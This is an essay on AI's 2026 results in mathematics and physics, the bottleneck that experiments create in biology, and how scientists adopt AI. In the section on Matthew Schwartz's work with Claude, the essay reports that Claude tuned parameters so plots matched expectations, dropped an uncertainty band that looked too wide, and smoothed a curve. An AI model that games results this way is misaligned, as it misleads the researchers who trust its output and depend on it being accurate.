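The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independent programs also checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard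 axioms. One of the independent programs checked the proof in less than half an hour.

This is about as certain as mathematics gets, but the proof was of the most famous problem in the subject, and hundreds of people were examining it. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October did not get that much attention. Xena notes that about 45% of them came with Lean code, and that nobody had yet run the extra tests on them systematically. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is a low rate, but it counts only the errors that people have found.

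In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture almost simultaneously. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question and concerns expressions like the determinant of a table of numbers. For the two rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc, and there are quick ways to compute it even for large tables. The permanent uses the same products but changes every minus sign to a plus, giving ad + bc, and nobody has found a quick general way to compute it. The conjecture implies that, for most number systems, no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Both proofs passed Lean. But VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, only AI readers had judged whether its Lean statements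 match the claims in the text. Volunteers checked this by hand for the Riemann hypothesis, but as the number of results grows, there will be fewer volunteers for each.

A proof can also be checked without anyone understanding it. In July, Tao warned that mathematics was very close to having a major result "proved and verified and no human can understand", according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Four months later, the Riemann proof came close to fitting that description. VentureBeat reports that Luke Sernau and his collaborators have since cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and that readable explanations are starting to appear. Most of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, and specialists may turn out to be able to understand the mathematics.

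### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

In 1954 the physicists Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists have tested its predictions in particle accelerators for decades, but they get those predictions from approximations and simulations. Nobody had proved that the full quantum theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had written such a proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the particles that carry a force but no matter.

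Most physicists had taken the result for granted. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that they were happy with the theory as it was, and a proof would matter mainly in some controversial corner case where sceptics wanted certainty. The problem had prestige but seemed too hard and not very urgent, so few people built careers on it. The blogger had not expected AI to solve it soon, because specialists disagreed about which assumptions a satisfactory construction should start from, rather than because of the problem's difficulty. Part of the task was therefore to persuade people that a given approach counted.

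To deal with this, OpenAI sent its proof to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory. He formed a committee with four other physicists and mathematicians, including Arthur Jaffe, a leading figure in making such theories rigorous, and Michael Douglas, who had followed progress on this problem for twenty years. *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) reported on 12 November that nobody could yet fully understand the proof.

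The committee didn't need to check the logic line by line, because Lean had done so. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Showing that some consistent theory exists is not enough, since a theory of particles that never interact is also consistent. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

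Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Here too the agents built on human work, and the committee's complaint suggests that a reader of the proof could not easily have told how much. Many people had objected when the committee kept the proof private during the review. On 25 November the committee released everything else OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed, and said that the physics community should decide how long such delays ought to last.

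The Clay Institute's prize problem requires a proof of the mass gap as well as a proof of existence. A mass gap means that every state of the theory except empty space has at least some fixed energy Δ, greater than zero. Light has no such gap, since a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. Gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force, are also massless, but physicists expect them to appear only bound together in particles that have mass. The question bears on where ordinary matter gets its mass. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, notes that the quarks in a human body account for very little of its mass, and that most of it comes from the energy of their motion and interaction. Simulations have long indicated that the gap exists, but no one has proved it, and the million-dollar prize is still available.

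### Fifty unpublished calculations

Ordinary physics research looks more like calculation than like proving a grand theorem. About six months ago Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he expected. He and a colleague then built TheoPhysEval, the set of 50 calculations on which GPT-6 Astra did so well. A model may have memorised anything that has appeared online, so they asked other physicists for minor unpublished findings. Contributors had to give up a possible paper or do a small research project for the test.

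Kagan-Kans reports that in September, Raju presented preliminary results in which leading models solved about 60% of the problems. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. The researchers gave it the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong. For most of them, it correctly identified a mistake in the human solution instead. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, and the one problem it missed was something of a trick question.

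Running all 50 problems cost less than $150. A score of 49 on so few problems is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%, but even 89% would be remarkable for work that takes a leading expert a day.

The corrections may be the more important finding. If the score rose from a little under 45 to 49, about one in ten of the reference answers was wrong, even though experts wrote them for a test and presumably took some care. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now runs one of his old papers through GPT-6 Astra each day, using a free subscription from OpenAI, and it has returned comments on nearly all of them. Theoretical physicists' checks on their work turn out to have been less reliable than they thought. A laboratory that had trained a model on those 50 answers would have rewarded it for several errors.

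Raju doesn't plan a second version. His contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could, and he thinks the test has reached the limit of well-defined calculations that people can do. He says one can still give a model open research questions, "but that's not an evaluation". Someone else had chosen each of the 50 problems, made it precise and confirmed that an answer existed, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model could find problems worth solving.

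### A physicist supervises Claude

Around the end of 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, tested how much of the work on a whole paper Claude Opus 4.5 could do. His account appears on Anthropic's website, though it is not especially flattering to Claude. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Schwartz picked the kind of problem he would give a second-year graduate student. When electrons and positrons collide, a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the resulting spray of particles. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, the Sudakov shoulder, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz was confident that he could do it himself. He first asked all the leading models to write the paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then made a plan of 102 smaller tasks with the models' help and had Claude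 work through it, giving instructions only in words.

Claude produced a professional-looking 20-page draft in three days. When Schwartz read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree with expectations. In one plot it had dropped a source of uncertainty because the resulting band looked too wide, and smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. Worse, the central formula was wrong, because Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz missed this at first and needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, it fixed the formula and everything that followed from it.

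After two weeks and 110 drafts, Schwartz had a paper that he thinks would normally have taken a year, with a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Claude saved time on tasks like standard cross-checks, each of which might take a student two weeks to learn and took Claude about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which checks to do. He also had GPT and Gemini go over Claude's calculations. They caught many errors, but AI judges can share mistakes, and Schwartz found a few places where all three models had missed the same terms.

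Some of these weaknesses have probably faded. In October a Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his PhD thesis in ten hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. But he already knew the right answer, just as Schwartz knew what a right answer would look like.

Hsu, by contrast, credits GPT-5 with the central idea of his 2025 paper in *Physics Letters B*, which asks whether one could add nonlinear terms to quantum mechanics without contradicting relativity. The idea was to use a formulation of quantum theory from the 1940s, in which the result must not depend on the order in which one moves distant regions forward in time. The question was also decades old, and the contribution was to apply the formulation to it.

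### Quantum gravity and other questions without a checker

Kagan-Kans, who spoke to Raju and half a dozen other theorists, writes that the biggest questions in physics are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them. In quantum gravity, for example, physicists have no agreed statement of the problem to enter into Lean, because they disagree about what the theory should be made of and which principles it should keep. Experiments can't settle the matter either, because the energy at which quantum effects of gravity should become strong is about a million billion times what the Large Hadron Collider reaches.

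Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra and about 400 million tokens to produce an 83-page paper, dated 25 November, that proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. VentureBeat reports that the theory recovers Einstein's equations in the appropriate limit and reproduces the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area. Other physicists contest the paper, and there is no formal check that could settle the disagreement.

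A proposal that didn't match known formulas would be ruled out, but matching them doesn't show that it's right. String theory and loop quantum gravity, two rival approaches, can each reproduce the entropy formula too, at least in some cases, and they can't both be right. The formula was also known from the start, so anyone developing a theory, human or AI, could keep adjusting the theory until it fitted. Schwartz's experience with the plots is a reason to take that possibility seriously. A theory like this might be a great discovery or an elaborate mistake, and people may argue about it for years without finding out which.

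Physicists can sometimes turn a vague question into a precise one. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, did this for the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. To define such a theory exactly, physicists would like to place it on a grid of points in space and time. The weak nuclear force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and for decades nobody knew how to preserve this on a grid. Craig supplied a strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof, with parts of it in Lean. He calls the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", with major questions still open. AI did well once Craig had turned the problem into something one could prove. Probably nobody could do the same for quantum gravity at present, because physicists would first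 have to agree on what needs proving.

### Whether recombining ideas is original

In August, before the solutions to Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's results in mathematics into two types. Some were counterexamples, such as the one Claude found to the Jacobian conjecture, which was hard to find among many possibilities but easy to check. Others applied a known technique where nobody had thought to use it. The unit distance result that Hsu discussed has features of both types. It is a counterexample to a conjecture that most specialists were trying to prove, and it used algebraic number theory, which few of them knew well. According to the essay, AI had not yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

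According to Hsu, Tao suggested that human researchers also mostly recombine ideas. If so, a definition of originality that rules out recombination would exclude nearly every mathematician. It would also overlook how hard it is to find the right combination. A specialist who knows 50 techniques can form 1,225 pairs, while a model that can use 1,000 can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three, nearly all of them useless. No model can try them all in depth, so one that keeps finding good combinations must have some way of identifying promising ones.

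The missing-expertise explanation also doesn't apply to the autumn results. The best number theorists had thought about the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and they certainly knew about Stepanov's method. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem in Claude's earlier paper on the zeta function had needed "a new real idea", which the paper seemed to provide. The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence of originality, because researchers in Madrid made the decisive change of approach and the agents completed it.

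Tao's argument has a gap, because even if 99% of research is recombination, a system that could do only that 99% might miss most of what later mathematicians use. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal this summer, expects people to keep supplying new theories and frameworks while AI fills in the technical details. Jacob Tsimerman, who also won one this summer and then joined OpenAI, told Understanding AI that he was sceptical of that limit. People had earlier said that AI would never do mathematics at all, he noted, and then that it would never get from contests to research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the summer's evidence was consistent with AI either having such a ceiling or not. The evidence now fits a ceiling less well, but the autumn's results answered questions that people had already asked, and most of those results started from a human strategy.

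The line between combining ideas and creating a theory is also less clear than the debate suggests. Around 1830, Évariste Galois studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions to work out which equations can be solved by taking roots. Equations and rearrangements were both familiar, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange had connected them sixty years earlier. Galois's work started a new theory because of the concept of a group, which later mathematicians used in geometry, physics and much else. Few of his contemporaries saw that it was the start of a new theory. By that standard, it will take years to find out whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory, because that depends on what mathematicians build with it.

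## Sciences that depend on experiments

Lean can check a short mathematical proof in seconds, while testing whether a drug slows the loss of sight in old age can take ten years and may still give an unclear answer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a check costs almost nothing and often comes as soon as a program produces a candidate, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and "partially informative". If laboratories want to train AI to be superhuman at experimental science, it will have to learn much of what it needs from tests like these.

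### What one experiment is worth as a score

Cost matters most in training, because a model needs many attempts at each task. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes at least some hours, and many take days. If each of 64 attempts needs one $500 experiment, the experiments cost $32,000 in total, compared with $480 for the computing in Mechanize's example of a long task. Expensive chips may also sit idle while cells grow. Kourabi and Patel suggest using a rubric to reward intermediate steps, which shortens the wait but again relies on a fallible judge.

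Experiments are also noisy. Suppose a recipe's protein yield varies by about 10% from run to run, and a new recipe's true average yield is 5% higher. If a laboratory runs each recipe once, the new one will give the higher yield only about 64% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, the laboratory needs about 63 runs of each.

Even a clear result can have several explanations. In October, 科学网's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026) described a test in which Google's agents designed molecules, had a robot try them out and used the results to plan the next round. In a screen involving the muscle protein myoglobin, the agents seemed to have found a better molecule. Then a control, a comparison sample that should give no signal if the effect is real, showed that the molecule wasn't recognising its target. Without the control, a training program would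 have rewarded the mistake. The agents changed their design rules, and the next round went better.

### One hypothesis on its way to a patient

Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposes hypotheses and analyses the data from experiments that test them. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how researchers used it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the centre of the retina. Robin proposed getting the cells that support the retina to take up and break down more debris.

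After some initial experiments, Robin recommended measuring which genes were active in cells treated with Y-27632, a compound that blocks a family of enzymes called ROCK. The researchers did so and found more activity in *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that moves fats out of cells. This suggested how the compound might work but didn't prove it. Robin then picked two more candidates, ripasudil and KL001, and the researchers found the same increase in *ABCA1* activity in cells treated with ripasudil.

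All of this happened in cells. Before a new drug reaches patients, it normally has to pass through these stages:

| Stage | Main question | Typical time | Rough cost | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in cells | Does it change the cells as hoped? | Days to weeks | Hundreds to thousands of dollars each | Varies |
| Tests in animals | Is it safe enough to try in people? | A year or more | Up to several million dollars | Varies |
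| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | A few million dollars | About 70% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | Around $10 million | About 33% |
| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | Tens of millions of dollars or more | 25% to 30% |

The times and pass rates for the three phases are figures from the FDA, the American drug regulator, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* collects. The costs are only orders of magnitude and vary a lot between diseases. Multiplying the pass rates gives

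0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06

or about 0.07 with the higher figure for phase 3. So of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, six or seven get through phase 3.

Ripasudil could be tested sooner than a new drug, because doctors in Japan already prescribe it as an eye drop for glaucoma and know a good deal about its safety. But a drop that works at the front of the eye may not reach the retina in useful amounts. The disease also progresses slowly, so a trial would probably have to follow patients for a year or two. If the trial failed, the cause might be Robin's idea, the dose, the way the drug enters the eye or the choice of patients. The work would take several years and tens of millions of dollars, and it would give a model a single score to learn from, with no simple way to tell which decision produced it.

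### How much faster a project can go

Suppose thinking takes up 30% of a project's time, including reading, planning and analysis, and experiments take up the other 70%. If AI makes the thinking *a* times faster and changes nothing else, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/a)

If waiting for experiments takes 70% of a project's time, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project about 1.37 times faster. Instant thinking makes it 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times faster. A superintelligence would therefore hardly improve on a model that thought ten times faster than people, as long as it had to wait for the same experiments. Amdahl's law limits the speedup more here than in AI research because more of the work happens outside a computer.

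Scientists already report something like this. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a September survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. In the example above, spending a quarter of the saved time on checking would reduce the speed-up from 1.43 to about 1.29.

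An optimist can fairly reply that this calculation keeps the experiments fixed, although choosing better ones is a large part of a good scientist's work. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute, complains in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* that "we fail 90 percent of the time". At that rate, a laboratory needs ten experiments on average for each success. If AI doubled the success rate to 20%, the laboratory would need only five, which would halve the total time spent on experiments. With instant thinking as well, the project would run about 2.9 times as fast. If AI also redesigned each experiment to take half the time, the project would run 5.7 times as fast.

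Faster results may also improve how people work. The materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder, who built an automated laboratory at Berkeley, says in the same article that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, while those who get rapid answers start asking different questions.

The reply is right, but it makes the speed-up depend on the experiments. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. For a project like the one above to go ten times as fast, its experiments would have to take a seventh of their present time, even if all the thinking were instant. That seems possible for tests in cells, where better choices and more robots can both help, but much less likely for a trial that has to wait two years to see whether patients lose their sight.

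A field can still speed up even if its individual projects don't, by running more of them in parallel or by having fewer of them fail. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, from 33% to 66%, about twice as many would get through phase 3, though each would take as many years as before.

### Ideas that passed a laboratory test

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and compare hypotheses. Asked for drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, it proposed several existing medicines and other compounds. Researchers tested selected candidates on four lines of leukaemia cells and one line of non-cancerous cells. Thakur reports that one compound, KIRA6, was most active against one of the leukaemia lines and less active against two others. In a 2025 study of liver scarring, two of three drugs that Co-Scientist had recommended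 significantly reduced scarring in organoids, small three-dimensional tissue models. With only three drugs tested, this result by itself is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After screening, 211 of them, about one in 1,500, went to a laboratory, and 17 of those (8%) met the target for binding. Nobody knows how many of the rest would have met it, because testing them would have taken far more work than producing them.

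AI has also improved laboratory methods. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. This kind of problem suits a model because the experiment is fairly quick and produces a number that can keep going up.

Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* lists examples that include, in materials science, a robotic system for making perovskites (a family of crystals used in solar cells) and an AI that built transistors from graphene and similar very thin materials. The list treats confirmations in a physical laboratory as the strongest evidence that such systems work. But I doubt it is a fair sample of what AI proposes, because people mostly publish the ideas that succeeded.

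No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Among earlier candidates, one was dropped in phase 1 and another failed in phase 2. The lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI, because drugs take years to get through trials and most fail anyway. At the usual pass rates, about one in 15 candidates that enter phase 1 gets through phase 3.

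Approval of zasocitinib wouldn't settle much either, because people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. A better test will be whether drugs from AI-heavy programmes pass phase 2 more often than others, since phase 2 is where a wrong idea about a disease usually shows up.

### Reading results and choosing the next experiment

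Much laboratory work consists of deciding whether to believe messy results. On 6 November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a test of this skill. It has 100 routine tasks with raw data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that tests built from published figures tend to leave out. OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, prepared the tasks from real experiments.

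DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points when it could reason at length, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. That is a large gain between two models released months apart, but the remaining errors could ruin an experiment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw two patterns of bands in a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong bacterial colony. In another, it missed some colonies on a plate and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI warns that a higher score doesn't make a model's judgement reliable in the laboratory.

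Choosing the next experiment seems to be harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each model received everything the laboratory knew at the time, proposed what to do next, and was marked on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't used it.

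In Sherburn's test of AI research, by contrast, Opus 5.5 beat the best expert at choosing experiments. Part of the difference may come from scoring. Sherburn measured what the chosen experiments achieved, while LabBench measures agreement with a decision that may not have been the best one. Reilly and colleagues also reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which lowers scores. Still, a model that chooses experiments on a computer can learn from a poor choice within hours, while a biologist may lose a month to one.

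*SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) gave an agent one simulated year and four greenhouse compartments to find the best way to control the climate for a crop, which left little room for mistakes. Across 48 sites, three cheap language models ended up close to a standard grower's setting. They did clearly worse than Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that balances promising options against untried ones. The models planted everything in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season affected what they planted. Stronger models might plan better, but practice of this kind is scarce because a real greenhouse would take a year to produce each score.

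### Automated laboratories as a source of reward

If experiments are the bottleneck, a company can build more laboratories and have robots run the experiments. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, raised $300 million in 2025 to do this. Kourabi and Patel describe its plan as reinforcement learning with rewards from physical experiments. A model tries its ideas in increasingly realistic simulators, and the best ideas are tested in a real laboratory. The company also collects failed results, which scientists rarely publish. Medra, another start-up, plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots and wants to supply data to companies that train models.

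The AI Scientists' Last Exam, a benchmark from a group of universities and companies, gives an idea of how fast an automated laboratory can return scores. Its organisers connected seven models to two such laboratories. The models proposed mixtures, machines made and measured them, and the models used the results to choose the next mixtures. DeepTech深科技 reports 4,079 experiments in 46,626 minutes of machine time, or about 11 minutes each. The organisers chose experiments with coloured and acidic solutions because these are cheap, quick and easy to repeat.

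A laboratory could train a model at that speed. Eight attempts at a task, each with 12 rounds, would need 96 experiments, or about 18 hours on one machine. A thousand such sets of attempts would take one machine about two years, but 100 machines could finish them in eight days. If each round instead needed a five-day cell test, 12 rounds would take 60 days however many robots the laboratory owned, because each round depends on the one before, and the model would get its final scores about six times a year.

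The models did poorly on the exam. One task was to match a target colour by mixing four ingredients, and in Sydney only 3 of 54 runs met the strict standard. With eight ingredients, none of 54 did. The organisers also introduced a hidden error into the machine that measured the liquids. In the 20 runs where this made a real difference, the models got back to the target 12 times. In one run, Claude noticed that an old recipe now gave a different result and concluded that the system had changed, but it kept combining old data with new until the last round. Gemini, the best model at finding recipes under normal conditions, did not recover in any of its three runs.

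Simulation would be an inexpensive way around the shortage of experiments if it were accurate enough. On finding recipes, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 in the real laboratories. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested a language model as a laboratory simulator by replaying requests from real laboratories. The model's answers differed from the records on 41% of requests when it had only a description of the task, and on 14% when it had the raw materials from the laboratory. A model trained on such a simulator would learn its errors along with the chemistry.

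Results on training with experimental feedback are more encouraging. GPT-5 and the automated laboratory of the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells. After six rounds, the cost of producing a protein was about 40% below the previous best. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), language models got better at finding important genes when they could see the results of earlier rounds, but a smaller system trained specifically to learn from such results improved much more. This fits the training claim well, at least where a laboratory can collect data from enough rounds to train on.

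Robots can't yet do most kinds of experiment. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry, that work with animals is much harder, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that people still set the goal and choose the tools in these demonstrations, and that a few successes can't show how often a rare accident would happen.

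### Why hurricanes are different

Weather forecasting, like biology, deals with the physical world, and AI has done very well at it. In the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. A better path forecast can help officials decide whether a city needs to evacuate.

One season has a limited number of storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to have related errors, so the model's lead may not stay this large. But the official forecasters could also consult AI models that season, which makes this model's lead over them more impressive.

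Scoring a hurricane forecast doesn't require an experiment, because the storm's actual path is known within five days. If about 85 tropical storms form around the world each year and each lasts a week, forecasting every six hours gives almost 2,400 forecasts to score. Forty years of records give about 95,000, and a computer can go through them without waiting for new storms.

Weather records are useful because a forecast doesn't change the storm. A new model can forecast a hurricane from 1998 using only what people knew at the time, and its forecast can be compared with the hurricane's recorded path. Medical records are also plentiful, but they show only what happened to patients under the treatments they received. They contain nothing about a drug that nobody had invented, and they can mislead even about old drugs, because doctors may have given the stronger of two drugs to sicker patients.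 A laboratory that wanted to use AI to prevent hurricanes, say by changing the clouds, would face much the same difficulty as a drug company.

### Which sciences are more like weather

The comparison suggests asking how soon the world returns a score, and whether old records can score a new idea. The answers differ a great deal between fields:

| Work | Wait for a new score | Can old records score new ideas? |
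|---|---|---|
| Forecasting storms and river floods | Hours to days | Yes, over decades |
| Predicting protein structures | Often months | Yes, with about 170,000 structures when AlphaFold trained |
| Finding mixtures and simple reactions | Minutes to days | Partly, but robots can add more |
| Designing long-lasting batteries | Months to years | Partly |
| Developing drugs and diets | Years | Rarely, because the treatment is new |

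Protein structure prediction resembles weather forecasting because both can draw on large existing records. Determining one structure in the laboratory can be slow, but biologists had spent decades adding structures to a public database before work on AlphaFold began. Much of astronomy is similar, since telescopes have produced large archives and a prediction about a star doesn't affect it. Solution chemistry and protein binding have less existing data, but robots can quickly produce more, and these seem the most likely fields for AI's next successes.

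Psychiatry, nutrition, ageing and ecosystem restoration are more like clinical medicine, because their questions are about what would happen if people did something new, and the answers take years. Quantum gravity is in a worse position because it has no feasible experiment.

Many fields have some questions that can be answered quickly or from existing data, and others that need new or slow experiments. A model can learn to read X-rays from old images whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, but it can't learn from them whether a new treatment would have saved the patient. An engineer can measure how much charge a new battery holds in an afternoon, but not how much it will hold in ten years. Researchers can sometimes use a faster substitute, such as heating a battery to age it sooner or measuring blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. Substitutes could make it much easier to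 train AI in slow sciences, but someone first has to run the slow experiment to check that the substitute predicts the result people care about.

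## Whether scientists will need AI and whether AI will still need them

AI already helps scientists write code, read papers and analyse data, though a two-year experiment still takes two years. Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoc at Virginia Tech, told APS News (2026) that a chatbot can cut a coding task from four or five hours to a 10- or 15-minute conversation. If such tasks take up a fifth of his week, he gets through his work as a whole about 1.2 times as fast. Few people now dispute that AI is useful in this way. It is less clear whether scientists without AI will lose out to those who have it, or whether any results are impossible to get without it.

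### How fast use has spread

The share of math preprints (papers posted online before journal review) that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In 6% of the August preprints, authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The true rate of use is probably higher, since some authors don't mention it, but part of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit it.

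Economists also adopted AI widely, but at first they didn't publish much more. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) reports signs of AI writing in 25% to 50% of economics working papers by the summer. In June he had argued that the number of papers had not risen dramatically. The number of working papers has since grown substantially, but the submission figures he obtained from conferences and journals show a less dramatic change.

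Sarah Demers of Yale says in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) that, within particle physics, theorists' work is changing fastest. Even the most eminent theorists use AI. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, who acknowledged OpenAI's models in two papers this year, says that many physicists find AI helpful with calculations that used to be "maybe too long".

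### More papers, and who gains from them

Physicists and mathematicians post most of their preprints on a website called arXiv. 虎嗅网 reports that arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics received about 30% more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, the section's annual growth had never exceeded 8%.

Submissions to arXiv as a whole have grown even faster. The site received roughly 9,900 in September 2016, according to *No. 028*, a newsletter issue about AI in science (Torres, 2026). It received 40,363 in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, according to an arXiv announcement quoted by Macgregor (2026). These figures imply growth of about 9% a year from 2016 to 2024 and about 41% a year since. In October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, but *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite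 author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 42,000 papers still arrived that month.

*Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) describes one innocent way this could happen. A mathematician has a rough proof. Her AI model finds a paper from the 1990s with almost the lemma she needs, then a counterexample to another step, which saves her weeks of trying to prove something false. It also speeds up a slow program. The strategy and every line of the proof are her own, but she finishes in half the time. If three in ten theorists doubled their output like this and the rest didn't change, a field would produce 30% more papers. The growth in physics could also come from newcomers, or from authors splitting their work into smaller pieces.

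If the number of papers grows by 30% and physicists spend as many hours reading as they did last year, the average paper gets 23% less attention. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, expects many papers "that are correct but that nobody cares about". He adds in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that in theoretical work, being interesting may matter more than being correct, since many breakthrough papers had flaws that others later fixed.

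In the largest study of whether scientists who use AI get ahead, published in *Nature* in 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But across fields, AI-assisted research covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. This is probably because AI works best where there is already a lot of data, which draws scientists towards the same questions.

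The study can't establish that AI caused the extra papers, because scientists who took it up early may also have had more money or more students. The study also mostly covers older kinds of machine learning, each built for a single task. A general model that can borrow a technique from a distant field might widen research instead. But researchers may also drift towards questions whose answers a model can check, which would narrow research again.

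The evidence that scientists who use AI have a competitive advantage is fairly good, but how much others need to follow them depends on how universities hire. A young physicist who writes two papers a year without AI is at a disadvantage if hiring committees count papers, but she may be fine if they read each candidate's best paper. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss this and other problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that academic incentives must change because the relative value of different kinds of work is changing quickly. It also suggests hiring practices that departments could adopt now, though it warns that changes may mean more work for professors for a while.

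### Results people could not have reached

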